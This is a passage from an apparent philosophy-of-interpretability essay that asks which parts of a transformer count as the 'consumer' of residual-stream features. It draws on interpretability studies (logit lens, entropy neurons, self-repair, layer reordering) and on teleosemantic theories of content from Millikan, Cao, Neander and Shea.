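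An advantage of the logit lens is that it uses the model's own weights. As a calculation of direct contributions, it is correct even where its output looks like nonsense, except that it divides by the standard deviation at the middle layer instead of the final one. But it doesn't guarantee that the direct contribution matters. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that later layers may overwrite the top token, and that information the model relies on may never appear near the top of the list. For example, *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports that the logit lens can't decode function vectors, even though adding them to the stream makes a model carry out a task.

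### Describing features by their outputs

On the unembedding view, a feature's content is the set of tokens it promotes. A description based on those tokens should therefore capture what the feature does better than one based on the texts that activate it. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) tested this on thousands of features from four models. Most of the features came from sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to express a model's internal vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary.

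They had a language model describe each feature from one of three kinds of evidence. The standard method used the texts that activate the feature most strongly. A second method used the tokens with the largest and smallest direct contributions, and a third used the tokens whose logits changed most when the researchers amplified the feature in a running model. To test each description, they generated texts while amplifying the feature and, separately, each of two random features. They then asked another language model which of the three sets of texts matched the description, a test that guessing would pass a third of the time.

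For residual-stream features in Gemma-2 2B, descriptions based on direct contributions passed 56.5 per cent of the time, against 49.2 per cent for those based on activating texts. Descriptions based on amplifying the feature passed 54.9 per cent of the time, so running the later layers was no better here than multiplying by the unembedding. But for features of the MLP layers' outputs in the same model, descriptions based on direct contributions passed only 37.2 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing.

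A second test measured how well a description predicts which sentences activate the feature, and activating texts generally did better on it. Combining the kinds of evidence worked best on both tests, which suggests that each kind leaves something out. In one of Gur-Arieh and colleagues' examples, a feature activates on sentences about competition in business and finance, while its output side promotes the concept of war. Together, these suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", but the unembedding view would include only the concept of war.

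It is hard to say how often a feature's input and output sides diverge. Gur-Arieh and colleagues manually compared the input and output descriptions of 100 features, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41 features. For 23, the output description was more general than the input description. Another 23 had descriptions of different but complementary aspects, and 13 had descriptions with no clear relation. The two sides are at least not independent. Some dictionary features seem "dead" because no text in a large collection activates them. Using prompts built from the tokens that such features promote, the researchers activated 62 per cent of the dead residual-stream features they tried, but only 9 per cent of the dead MLP features.

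Gur-Arieh and colleagues also acknowledge that a method based on the vocabulary can describe only what tokens can express. A feature that tracks position in a text, for example, has no obvious word for its content. The view that the unembedding fixes content therefore implies that such a feature has no content about position.

### Features with little direct effect

The main problem with the unembedding view is that direct contributions are a poor guide to what many features do, especially in the first half of the network. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) sampled 6,800 features, 100 from every layer of Gemma-2 2B and 9B, and listed the 20 tokens to which each feature made the largest direct contributions. A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that appear in its list. Its output score measures how probable the best-ranked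 token from the list becomes when the feature is amplified after the words "In my experience," with a small adjustment for the token's rank.

In the first half of both models, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features in between scored low on both, so their lists matched neither the tokens that activated them nor the tokens they promoted. Very few features scored high on both measures. Around 60 per cent of all features had output scores below 0.01.

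The unembedding view gives a sensible answer for a feature in layer 22 that has forms of "hair" at the top of its list. This feature has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it by a suitable amount leads the model to write about a girl with messy hair. A feature in layer 8 has forms of "primary" at the top of its list and responds strongly to that word, with an input score of 0.82, but its output score is 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues amplified it greatly, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary".

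According to the unembedding view, the layer 8 feature represents that "primary" is likely to come next. This is almost never true when the feature is active, because the word has just occurred. The later layers use the feature as a sign that the current word is "primary", and they produce "school". If content depends on successful use, the feature more plausibly represents that the current word is "primary", and the unembedding does not reveal that content.

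Direct contributions also matter in practice. When Arad and colleagues kept only features with output scores above 0.9, the average number of tokens from the feature's list in each generated text rose from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Part of the gain came from leaving out early layers, but filtering also raised the average among late-layer features, which was about 0.8 beforehand. So even among late features, only some act on the output much as their direct contributions predict.

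In *Query Lens*, Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026) measured the mismatch by comparing two lists of tokens for each feature. One list held the 25 tokens with the largest direct contributions, and the other held the 25 that rose most in the model's ranking when they amplified the feature after neutral openings such as "Findings show that". On average, the lists shared only 12.6 per cent of their tokens in GPT-2 small and 6 to 8 per cent in three newer models. A tuned lens did no better. Their own method, which also estimates effects that pass through later layers, raised the overlap to 15.2 per cent in GPT-2 small and 9 to 11 per cent in the others, and its relative advantage was greatest for early features. The gains were modest, so leaving out later layers accounts for only part of the mismatch. Some of the rest may arise because both calculations assume small changes, while amplification makes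 large ones.

A simpler problem is that the unembedding uses the feature at the wrong position. In the induction example, the previous-token head writes its feature at "Potter", where the unembedding predicts what follows "Potter". The feature's direct contribution, however large, therefore affects whether the model predicts "smiled", but its useful effect comes later, at the second "Harry".

A defender of the view could restrict it to the last few layers, where it fits the evidence well. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes Claude Sonnet 4.5 responding to a request to count to five and introspect deeply. In the middle layers, a lens that averages over effects through later layers read out words such as "halfway", which appeared in neither the request nor the reply. In the final few layers, the readout switched to the predicted next token. But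 the restricted view still needs a different account of what consumes the features in earlier layers, which include most of the features that researchers want to interpret.

### When one matrix reads and writes

The "primary" example is less strange than it looks, because Gemma-2, like GPT-2, has tied embeddings. The matrix that turns each input token into its first vector is also the unembedding matrix. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) credits the practice to Press and Wolf (2017), who found that it improved predictions and saved parameters. *Kronecker Embeddings* lists Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 among models with tied embeddings, and DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B among larger models without them.

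Let eₜ be the shared vector for token t. Ignoring normalisation, the direct contribution of an input token t to the logit for a token w is e_w · eₜ. When w is t itself, this is the squared length of eₜ, which is usually large. The direct effect of reading "primary" is therefore to predict another "primary", and a feature that preserves the identity of the current token tends to have the same effect. The dot product is also symmetric, so if "New" directly promotes "York" by some amount, "York" directly promotes "New" by the same amount, though only the first helps predict English. The layers in between have to correct for both effects.

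In a tied model, a word near the top of a feature's list may therefore reflect what the feature has carried over from the input. Arad and colleagues' input score depends on this overlap, because they compute it by looking for input tokens in a list produced with the unembedding. The list for one of their layer 18 features begins with forms of "contact" and also includes "lenses", and amplifying the feature makes the model repeat "lenses". The list seems to contain both the word that activates the feature and the word that often follows it.

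Training shapes the shared matrix more for its output role than for its input role. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, found that tied matrices are closer to the unembeddings of similar untied models than to their input embeddings. Early in training, updates from the matrix's output role outweigh those from its input role, and scaling up the input updates reduced the bias toward the output. They also found that this bias makes the early layers' contributions to the stream less effective.

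This gives the unembedding view some support, since it shows that output prediction shapes even the vectors that enter the network. But it also shows that vectors suited to output prediction can be less suitable for the early layers. If the unembedding were the only consumer that mattered, we wouldn't expect a matrix so well suited to it to make the rest of the network work less well.

### Acting through the final normalisation

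Some last-layer neurons strongly affect the output while promoting hardly any tokens, even though they have no later heads or MLP layers to act through. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies these neurons, which are called entropy neurons after the measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over tokens. Their output weights are large but point in directions that the unembedding maps almost to zero.

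The existence of such directions is surprising because GPT-2 small's unembedding maps 768 dimensions to 50,257 logits, so it could use every dimension. Stolfo and colleagues computed the matrix's singular value decomposition and found that the singular values dropped close to zero at around the 755th. That leaves roughly a dozen directions with almost no direct effect on any logit, and the entropy neurons write almost exclusively to those.

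They can still change the output because the model divides the stream by its overall size before the unembedding reads it. Many current models, including the LLaMA family, use root-mean-square normalisation, which divides a vector by the square root of the average of its squared coordinates and doesn't subtract the mean. Suppose the stream is (2, 0, 0) and the difference between the logits for two tokens is simply the first coordinate after normalisation:

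before: √((4 + 0 + 0) / 3) ≈ 1.15, so the logit difference is 2 / 1.15 ≈ 1.73

after adding (0, 2, 0): √((4 + 4 + 0) / 3) ≈ 1.63, so the logit difference is 2 / 1.63 ≈ 1.22

The weights for the difference use only the first coordinate, which is zero in the added vector, so the vector's direct contribution is zero. Yet if these were the only two tokens, the probability of the favoured one would fall from about 85 to 77 per cent. Adding (0, 10, 0) instead would reduce it to about 58 per cent. No multiple of the vector would make the other token more likely, because dividing by a positive number can't change the sign of the difference.

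Stolfo and colleagues tested for this route by replacing a neuron's activation with its average and measuring the change in the loss, first normally and then with the divisor held at its original value. The second measurement gives the neuron's direct effect. For 100 randomly chosen last-layer neurons in GPT-2 small, the two measurements did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons they differed substantially, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. They also found such neurons in several other models, including LLaMA2 7B.

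A later experiment removed the route by using versions of GPT-2 that work without normalisation (*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, 2025). In the original GPT-2 Medium, disabling the top three entropy neurons lowered the entropy of the predictions by over 3 per cent and changed the loss by only 0.1 per cent. In the version without normalisation, disabling them changed neither the entropy nor the loss.

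These neurons seem to limit the model's confidence. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 small 100-token sequences of web text, each followed by an exact copy, which the model's induction heads help it to continue with high confidence. When they capped one entropy neuron's activation at its first-pass average, the entropy on the second pass fell by up to 70 per cent, so the neuron had been holding the model's confidence down. This slightly increases the loss when the model is right and prevents very large losses when it is confidently wrong. Disabling three induction heads brought the neuron's activation close to its first-pass level, so it appears to respond to a sign that the text is repeating. The effect may not always run in this direction. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), which had earlier proposed that these neurons act through normalisation, notes cases in which increasing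 a neuron's activation lowered the entropy.

Even when the unembedding reads a neuron's output, the tokens that the neuron promotes may not show its function. Stolfo and colleagues found a neuron in Pythia 410M that makes the model less confident by moving its predictions closer to the overall frequencies of tokens. The neuron suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones, because the model otherwise predicts common tokens even more often than they occur. A description based on its promoted tokens would be "rare words", which leaves out its effect on the model's confidence.

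The view could accommodate these cases if the consumer were the final normalisation and the unembedding together, and if content could include how confident to be as well as which tokens to expect. An entropy neuron's output might then describe the current prediction as unreliable and direct the model to spread probability over more tokens, much as the bee's dance describes where nectar is and directs other bees to it. But the only reason to include the normalisation is that the neuron's effect passes through it. By the same reasoning, the consumer of a layer 5 feature would include the heads and MLP layers in layers 6 to 11 that its effects pass through.

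## The view that the whole later network is the consumer

If a feature's consumer has to include everything that the feature's effects pass through, one might as well call the whole later network the consumer. That includes every head and MLP layer that runs after the feature appears, as well as the final normalisation and the unembedding. In GPT-2 small, the consumer of a feature written by the layer 5 MLP would be all 79 components with direct access to it, taken as a single system.

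This view keeps the advantage of treating the unembedding as the consumer, since the later network also ends in logits that the training loss scores. It also makes better sense of early features, such as the layer 8 feature for "primary", because it includes what later layers do with them. And nobody has to choose among the many possible ways to group heads.

### What a receiver must be able to do

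The philosopher Rosa Cao makes a similar argument about the brain in "A teleosemantic approach to information in the brain" (2012). She asks whether neurons really send each other meaningful signals, and sets two requirements for a receiver. It must be competent, meaning that it can gain rewards from its environment by acting on the signals, and it must have some flexibility in how it responds to them. A bee that watches a dance plausibly meets both requirements, because it can find nectar by following the dance and can also ignore it.

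A single neuron is a much weaker candidate for the consumer. Hutto and Myin, in *Evolving Enactivism*, quote Cao's remark that the world of such a receiver would be "claustrophobically small", with signals that mean something like "I'm active!" Cao compares the neuron to the man in John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it by following rules for handling the symbols. The neuron responds to local conditions and rewards, which evolution has coordinated with what benefits the organism. But the organism acts in the world and gains or loses by it, so Cao treats the whole organism as the clearest case of a user of meaningful information.

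A head or an MLP layer has even less claim to competence than a neuron. A neuron is a living cell with some local rewards of its own, whereas nothing separately scores the output of a head or an MLP layer. The training loss does score the unembedding's output, but the unembedding is the least flexible component because, apart from the effect of the final normalisation, each unit of a feature adds the same amount to a given logit in every text.

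Heads and MLP layers are more flexible than that. A feature that enters a head's query has an effect that depends on the keys, and a neuron's response depends on whether the rest of the stream has brought it near its threshold. The later network combines all of this flexibility. It can turn the "primary" feature into "school" in one text and presumably into "election" in another. (One could also call a receiver flexible if it would have come to respond differently after a different history. But this is true of every trained weight, so it would rule out nothing.)

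The later network is therefore the only candidate that does reasonably well on both requirements. However, it is rewarded only in a weak sense. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, but a finished model gains nothing from a good prediction while it runs. Cao's argument also favours the whole organism as the consumer, and the counterpart of an organism is the whole model, including the layers that produce the feature. The later network is more like the later stages of processing in a brain, and Cao grants areas of the brain only a minimal kind of content.

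Hutto and Myin extend Cao's verdict on single neurons to all neural activity, so that no part of the brain sends or receives content. A parallel argument would leave features in the residual stream with no content. To resist that argument, a defender needs a reason to stop at the later network. The best reason is probably that the later network is the smallest system that contains everything the feature can affect and produces an output that is scored in training.

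### Direct and total effects

The experimental case for the view begins with experiments that remove part of a network. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways of measuring the result. The total effect is the change in output when the consequences of the removal spread through the network, while the direct effect is the change in output when every other component is held at its original value. The two differ when later components respond to the removal.

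Suppose a feature adds 2 to the logit for the right token. Removing it costs 2 logits directly. If later components respond by restoring 1.4, then:

total effect = −2 + 1.4 = −0.6

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the total change in the logit minus the change in the direct effect, which here is −0.6 − (−2) = 1.4. But these numbers could arise in two quite different ways:

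| Case | Feature's contribution | Later component's contribution | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup, feature present | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Backup, feature removed | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Erasure, feature present | 2 | −1.4 | 0.6 |
| Erasure, feature removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the feature lowers the logit by 0.6 under both backup and erasure. Under backup, a later component that was inactive replaces most of the feature's contribution. The total effect therefore understates the feature's role, since the feature supplies the whole contribution in an ordinary run. Under erasure, a later component normally cancels most of the feature's contribution and stops when the feature is removed. Here the direct effect overstates the feature's role, because its net contribution is never more than 0.6.

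### Self-repair

Both patterns occur in real models. McGrath and colleagues studied a language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the combined output of all the heads in one attention layer with its outputs on other prompts, and measured how the direct effects of later layers changed.

In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more to the token that the model had favoured (backup), and late MLP layers that had been pushing that token down did so less (a reduction in erasure). For layers in the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit, the same proportion as in the invented example. Early layers had almost no direct effect, but removing them had large total effects, so their influence ran almost entirely through the later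 network.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair on ordinary text too, even when they removed only one head. They tested every head in Pythia-1B on a million tokens and saw the same effect in several other models. The repair was incomplete and very uneven. When they removed a given head, later components might barely respond on one token but overcompensate on another, making the prediction better than it was with the head in place.

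Some of this repair doesn't require any head or MLP layer to respond, because it comes from the final normalisation. If S is the number that the model divides by before the removal and S′ the number afterwards, then:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so S/S′ is slightly more than 1. Suppose it is 1.02, the original logit is 15 and the direct loss is 2. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 2 = −1.74, so scaling up what remains in the stream recovers 0.26 of the 2 lost. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation explains up to about 30 per cent of self-repair on average, though they treat the figure as rough.

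Self-repair matters to the choice of consumer because it suggests that some tasks don't belong to any particular head. Rushing and Nanda discuss the hypothesis that the stream holds an estimate of the final output, which each layer adjusts to reduce the remaining error. Under this hypothesis, an early component writes a feature for a task to be done, such as copying a name. The first later head that can do the task does it, and probably writes a feature indicating that the task is complete. If that head is missing, the next capable head does it instead.

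Supporters of this view have some evidence for it. In the task with John and Mary, certain later heads copy names only when researchers remove the usual mover heads. When Rushing and Nanda gave these backup heads the stream that the mover heads normally read, the backup heads began to copy names. If whichever capable head comes first can use a feature, it seems arbitrary to call only one of those heads its consumer.

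But the hypothesis doesn't fit every head. Rushing and Nanda informally observed that previous-token heads and induction heads don't seem to be repaired, so the features that connect them may well have particular consumers. Removing a component can also put the network into a state that no text would produce, and some of the repair may be a side effect of that. The experiments removed heads and layers rather than features, and McGrath and colleagues leave open whether later layers also replace missing features or only make up for the lost logits.

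### Deleting and reordering layers

Networks can also tolerate the loss of whole layers. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Without retraining, the altered models kept 72 to 95 per cent of the original top predictions. Deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic, as was swapping the last two layers in Pythia models. In the middle of the network, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one. An appendix to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* similarly reports that only the first layer was crucial and that deleting any other made predictions very slightly worse.

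Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, made more drastic changes to Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers. They skipped a block of middle layers, ran it in reverse order, ran it in ten random orders, or ran its layers in parallel on the same input and averaged the results. In most of these tests, performance on five benchmarks declined gradually as the block grew. Even reversing the layers did less harm than skipping them, so the layers still contributed something useful when their input came from the wrong layers.

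These results are some evidence against the view that single components are the consumers. When layer 7 runs before layer 6, no component in layer 7 can read what layer 6 writes. If features often depended on one particular component in the next layer, swapping the two layers should do a lot of damage. It usually does little, which suggests that later components can use the same features, or that much of what each layer writes doesn't depend on the other.

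However, the layers of the later network aren't interchangeable. When Sun and colleagues replaced the middle layers with copies of the centre one, performance quickly fell to the level of guessing, the worst result of any change they tried. So the middle layers do different jobs. The order of the layers also mattered more for mathematical problems than for tests of common sense, as one would expect if some layers build on the results of earlier ones.

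Rare uses of a feature are also hard to see in average scores. A model that keeps 95 per cent of its top predictions has changed one in twenty, and many tokens are easy to predict from the words just before them. A feature that matters for one token in a thousand could lose its only consumer without visibly changing the average.

### Layers that undo each other

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what each layer of an intact model adds to the stream with what the next layer adds, over about 100,000 tokens. If layers only built on one another, these vectors should mostly be at right angles or point in similar directions. In five of the seven model families studied, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the next layer's vector tended to point partly in the opposite direction, with an average cosine of about −0.2. If the two vectors were equally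 long, the next layer would be removing about a fifth of what the previous one had written. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models didn't show this pattern.

The next layer responds to the previous one. When Patrawala and colleagues doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer could write some of it back, especially early in the network. The response also depends on direction. For every unit the previous layer had added, the next layer removed about one unit along some directions, cancelling the addition, and added about half a unit more along others.

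Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer removes the ones that don't fit the context. For example, a layer might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million" at the token "202" in "1,808,202", and the next layer might remove the wrong ones. They did not test this explanation directly.

If it is right, the stream holds some lasting features and others that last only one layer. The whole later network is a poor description of what consumes a short-lived feature, because only the next layer can read it and later layers receive at most the results. The feature may still have been useful, since rejecting a wrong candidate could require reading it first.

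### Finding features through the later network

If the later network is the consumer, its responses should be a good guide to which directions are features. A standard sparse autoencoder learns to reproduce an internal vector as closely as possible, regardless of what later layers do with that vector. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) warn in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* that such an autoencoder may therefore learn more about the structure of the dataset than about the network's computation.

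They instead put the reconstructed vector back into the running model and train the dictionary to minimise the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the original ones. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

Suppose one reconstruction is off by 1 unit along a direction that doesn't affect the later layers, and another is off by 0.2 along a direction that determines whether the model predicts "Potter" or "smiled". Their squared errors are 1 and 0.04, so the standard method rates the second reconstruction much better. The end-to-end method rates the first better, because only the second changes the prediction.

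Braun and colleagues' end-to-end dictionaries explained more of the network's performance than standard dictionaries did, with fewer features in total and fewer active at once. Their features were also no harder to interpret. This suggests that some features in standard dictionaries represent differences that hardly affect the later network.

It is less clear that the result favours the whole later network over its parts. A direction that no head or neuron reads can't affect the prediction through them, so the component view also implies that such directions are unimportant. The model can also reach the same output in a different way. In the backup example, a dictionary that left out the feature would lose only 0.6 logits, although the feature normally contributes 2.

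### Where does the consumer begin?

A more basic difficulty is that the boundary between producer and consumer moves with every layer. In GPT-2 small, the consumer of a layer 5 MLP feature has 79 components, and the consumer of a layer 6 MLP feature has 66. For a feature that the last MLP layer writes, only the final normalisation and the unembedding are left, so the view becomes the same as the unembedding view.

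The later network also produces features. A head in layer 6 is part of the consumer of the layer 5 feature and the producer of whatever it writes. These roles are compatible when the head reads one feature and writes another. But a later neuron may also strengthen the feature it reads, as many neurons do in Llama-3.2-3B. When a component in layer 9 reads that feature, part of the feature's strength comes from a neuron that is also part of its consumer under this view.

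One could reply that a moving boundary is to be expected, because Millikan sometimes treats producer and consumer as the same system before and after the representation occurs. This is a fair reply, but Millikan's consumers also have functions that explain why they exist. "Layers 6 to 11 and the unembedding" and "layers 7 to 11 and the unembedding" are overlapping parts of one network, distinguished only by where a given feature happened to appear. It is doubtful that each part has its own function.

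Lad and colleagues come closer to a fixed boundary. They propose that models build up features in an early-to-middle stage and start turning them into predictions about halfway through the network. In the earlier stage, they write, features are "produced, rather than consumed" to make a concrete prediction. This is a narrow sense of consumption, since an induction head in the first half of a network may already be using a feature to determine where it attends. Their evidence also comes from the logit lens, which is least reliable in those layers. They also say that the boundaries between their stages are fuzzy.

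The same problem arises for brains. In a comment on Sebastián and Artiga's *Information and Metacognition*, Cao points out that some theories of signalling were designed for signals that are separate from the agents using them, and doubts that successive stages of visual processing fit this model. It is also an open question which parts of the brain should count as senders and receivers. In *Signaling in the Brain* (2014), Cao considers whether synapses (the junctions between neurons) or glial cells would fit these roles better than neurons.

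### Used and incidental features

Treating the whole later network as the consumer may also fail to separate the features the network uses from those that merely affect it. If any effect on the logits counted as use, the network would use nearly everything in the stream, because normalisation lets nearly everything there affect the logits.

Requiring a large total effect doesn't solve this. A feature with a perfect backup would have a total effect of zero, even if the model relied on it in every ordinary run. McGrath and colleagues warn that the more important parts of a network may be more robust to removal. Removing a feature might also do a lot of harm simply because it puts the network into an unfamiliar state.

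A follower of Millikan would instead count only the effects that helped to reduce the loss and so explain why training left the later network as it is. But the success of a larger consumer depends on more conditions, which again raises the problem of the spider in the flowers. Millikan's rule that represented conditions vary with the form of the representation helps somewhat. One can hold the rest of the stream fixed, vary the strength of the "primary" feature, and work out what would have to change in the text for the predictions to stay good. Presumably, the change would be in whether the current word is "primary". This narrows down the feature's content, provided that the later network uses the feature at all.

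### Consumers within consumers

A better reply is that consumers can be nested. Millikan's consumers of the bee dance are mechanisms inside the watching bees, but these mechanisms exist because they helped bring food to the hive. Likewise, success in a transformer could be judged by how well the whole later network predicts, while a head or a group of neurons inside it responds to the feature. A feature would then count as used if some inner component responds to it and this response has helped the later network predict.

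In the "Harry Potter" example, the inner consumer of the previous-token feature is the induction head, which reads it as a key, and the outer consumer is the later network, which predicts "Potter". The head doesn't need a reward of its own, because its function is to contribute to the network's success. It also doesn't need to be very flexible, as long as the system around it can use its output in different ways.

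Nesting deals with most of the difficult cases. A feature with a perfect backup still counts as used, because an inner component responds to it in an ordinary run. A feature that affects the logits only by making the stream slightly larger doesn't count as used, unless changing the stream's size is how it helps, as with the entropy neurons. A candidate output that the next layer suppresses may also count as used, though only by that layer.

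There is some evidence that responses inside the later network are specific enough for this. When McGrath and colleagues removed an attention layer, in their examples one later attention layer compensated and the direct effects of the others hardly changed. Rushing and Nanda found that much of the repair in the final MLP layer often came from a few neurons. In Llama-7B, where each MLP layer has 11,008 neurons, the top neuron alone made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of the cases they examined.

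But the neurons that responded varied from text to text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important for repair on more than 16 per cent of the tokens examined. If features are used in the same way, the whole later network may be a feature's stable consumer, while the components within it that use the feature change from text to text. Finding those components would require tests that alter the input to a single component, such as path patching, because removing the feature everywhere mixes all the responses together.

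A critic could say that this reply gives up the original view, because the inner components now account for everything that distinguishes one feature from another, and the later network only determines what counts as success. If so, a theory of content might be able to keep that standard of success without a consumer.

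## Theories of content that need no consumer

Consumers inside a network raise a problem of circularity. Bees that watch a dance succeed by reaching nectar, which isn't a representation. But a head in layer 7 that reads a feature from layer 5 usually writes another feature. If the first feature's content depends on whether the head's output was right, and whether it was right depends on the second feature's content, the explanation may presuppose the kind of content it is meant to explain. Shea (2018) raises this problem for layers of processing in the brain in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, but doesn't treat it as fatal. One solution is to judge success at the logits, as the nested view does. But then the network's task supplies the standard of success, which raises the question of what the consumer adds.

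Suppose a feature in the middle layers of a language model is strong when the text is in French, and later layers use it to choose French words. Its strength correlates with several things: the preceding words are French, the author is writing in French, and the next word will be French. These usually occur together, but just after a line of French dialogue in an English novel, the preceding words are French and the next word is English. On Millikan's theory, the feature represents something about the next word, because raising the logits of French words has improved predictions only when a French word followed.

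### Adding a condition on the input

The smallest departure from Millikan keeps the consumer and adds a requirement. In *Consumers need information* (2007), Shea proposed that a state represents a condition only if it carried information about that condition during the period when selection was shaping its use. "Information" here means correlation:

P(condition | state) ≠ P(condition)

A French feature easily meets the requirement if French makes up 5 per cent of the words in the training data but 95 per cent of the words that follow a strong activation of the feature.

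The input condition is meant to make explanations that appeal to content more informative. If content depends only on outputs, "the feature represents that the next word is French" means roughly that the later layers' response to the feature succeeds when the next word is French. Saying that the model predicted well because it represented the next word correctly is then close to saying that it predicted well because the conditions for predicting well held. Shea, following Peter Godfrey-Smith, compares this to explaining a sleeping pill's effect by its power to cause sleep. Such an explanation isn't empty, but the input condition adds to it by giving a reason to expect a French word when the feature is strong.

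Shea concedes that the two theories make different predictions only in rather exotic cases, such as a state that arises at random and happens to prompt useful behaviour. Training makes such cases unlikely in a transformer. If a feature came on at random and made the model favour French words, it would mislead the model 19 times out of 20, and training would presumably weaken the response. A more realistic case is a direction that makes a model write French when a researcher adds it to the stream, although ordinary text never activates it. Later layers respond to it, but it carries no information about the text, so it fails the input condition. (Millikan's theory would probably deny it content too, because it has no past successes.)

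Evidence for content must therefore include both recordings on ordinary text, which can show that a French word is more likely when the feature is active, and interventions, which can show that later layers depend on the feature.

### Content from the producer

Karen Neander drops the consumer and looks at the part of the system that makes the representation. The central rule in Neander's *A Mark of the Mental* (2017) is roughly this:

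R represents that C is present if and only if the system that produces R has the function of producing it in response to C, in virtue of its being C

The last clause requires C itself to make the causal difference, rather than something that merely accompanies it. Neander calls these response functions. For example, when the light fades, many animals produce melatonin, which makes them sleepy. Evolution could select for that response because producing melatonin at random times would have been less useful.

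The standard test case is a frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things, most of which are edible insects. Millikan holds that the frog's visual state represents food, because only food explains how snapping kept frogs alive. Neander holds that it represents something small, dark and moving, because the frog's visual system can't detect nutritional value and evolution can't have selected it for a sensitivity it never had.

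Neander's theory covers only sensory and perceptual representations, so applying it to a language model means treating the tokens as something like sensory input. The layers that write the French feature can respond to earlier tokens but not to the next one, which hasn't appeared yet. On this theory, the feature must therefore represent something about the words so far, or about whatever caused them, and can't represent that the next word will be French.

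A researcher could test what a feature that responds to French text represents by giving the model invented words with French spellings and endings, and real French sentences made mostly of words shared with English. If the feature responded strongly to the invented words and hardly at all to the real sentences, it would represent French-looking words rather than French. The researcher would also need evidence from training that the early layers came to respond this way because the response was useful.

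The author's decision to write in French lies further back in the causal chain. According to Neander's "distality principle", the visual system represents cows because it has the function of responding to cows by responding to the light they reflect, and not the other way round. Similarly, a model might respond to the author's choice of language by responding to tokens, in which case the feature would represent that choice.

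Martinez, in a review of *A Mark of the Mental*, doubts that causation is definite enough to settle such questions. In some contexts, it is reasonable to say that a toad responds to bugs by responding to their visible features, and that would restore the content that Neander rejects. Martinez also cites the data-processing inequality, a theorem which implies that the last state in a simple causal chain carries at least as much information about nearer causes as about more distant ones. In a transformer, the tokens completely determine the feature's strength, so the feature can't carry more information about the author than about the tokens, and the amount of information alone is never a reason to choose the author over the tokens as the feature's content.

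Intermediate strengths cause a further difficulty. On Neander's theory, a system can represent things it never encountered while acquiring its functions, provided that similarities among its states mirror similarities among the things they represent. Mendelovici and Bourget, in *Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental*, object that this leaves the new contents indeterminate, because the mirroring can be distorted. Suppose training produced only strengths near 0 for English and near 10 for French. A strength of 5 on a mixed text would stand for something in between, but the theory wouldn't determine whether that was 30 or 60 per cent French.

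Neander's theory also changes what counts as an error. A healthy frog that snaps at a small, dark, moving pellet has represented it correctly, but a brain-damaged frog that tries to catch an experimenter's hand has misrepresented the hand. In the English novel, the French feature would likewise be correct just after the closing quotation mark, even if it led the model to predict a French word. Shea objects that such contents explain failure poorly, since a frog surrounded by inedible pellets goes hungry even though none of its visual states is wrong. Neander would reply that these contents serve to explain how the frog's visual system processes its input, not whether the frog gets fed.

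### Content from the task

Shea's 2018 theory considers both what a state responds to and what it causes, but gives no component a special role in fixing content. The theory combines a task function with an exploitable relation, such as a correlation, between a system's internal states and the world. A task function is an outcome that the system can reach in varied circumstances and that design or a process such as evolution or learning has given it. A state represents the condition whose correlation with it directly explains how the system's internal steps perform the task.

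The word "directly" excludes many correlations. The frog's visual state correlates with small, dark, moving things, but this explains the frog's survival only when combined with the fact that such things are often nutritious. The state's correlation with flying food explains survival without that further fact. Shea calls this kind of correlation "unmediated explanatory information", and he agrees with Millikan about the frog.

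*The Concept of Representation in ML* recommends Shea's theory for language models because it lets learning from feedback, as well as evolution, give states their content. For Shea, training gives a network task functions because it replaces weights that produce wrong outputs and stabilises those that produce right ones. Predicting words in French text seems to be one such function, since a model can do it from many different cues and training has reinforced it. Content still depends on a network's history, so if a file of random numbers happened to match a trained model's weights, the resulting network would have no settled content until feedback began to shape it.

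Shea illustrates the theory with ALCOVE, a small neural network that John Kruschke introduced in 1992, and supposes that it has been trained to sort objects into two boxes. Its input nodes respond to features such as size and brightness, its hidden nodes respond to individual objects, and its output nodes correspond to the two categories. A hidden node's activity raises the probability that the object has certain visual features, that it is a particular object, and that it belongs to category A, among other things. Shea concludes, without needing to identify a consumer, that the node represents the particular object. The sequence from features to object to category explains how the network sorts, and the explanation would leave out a step if the hidden node also represented the category.

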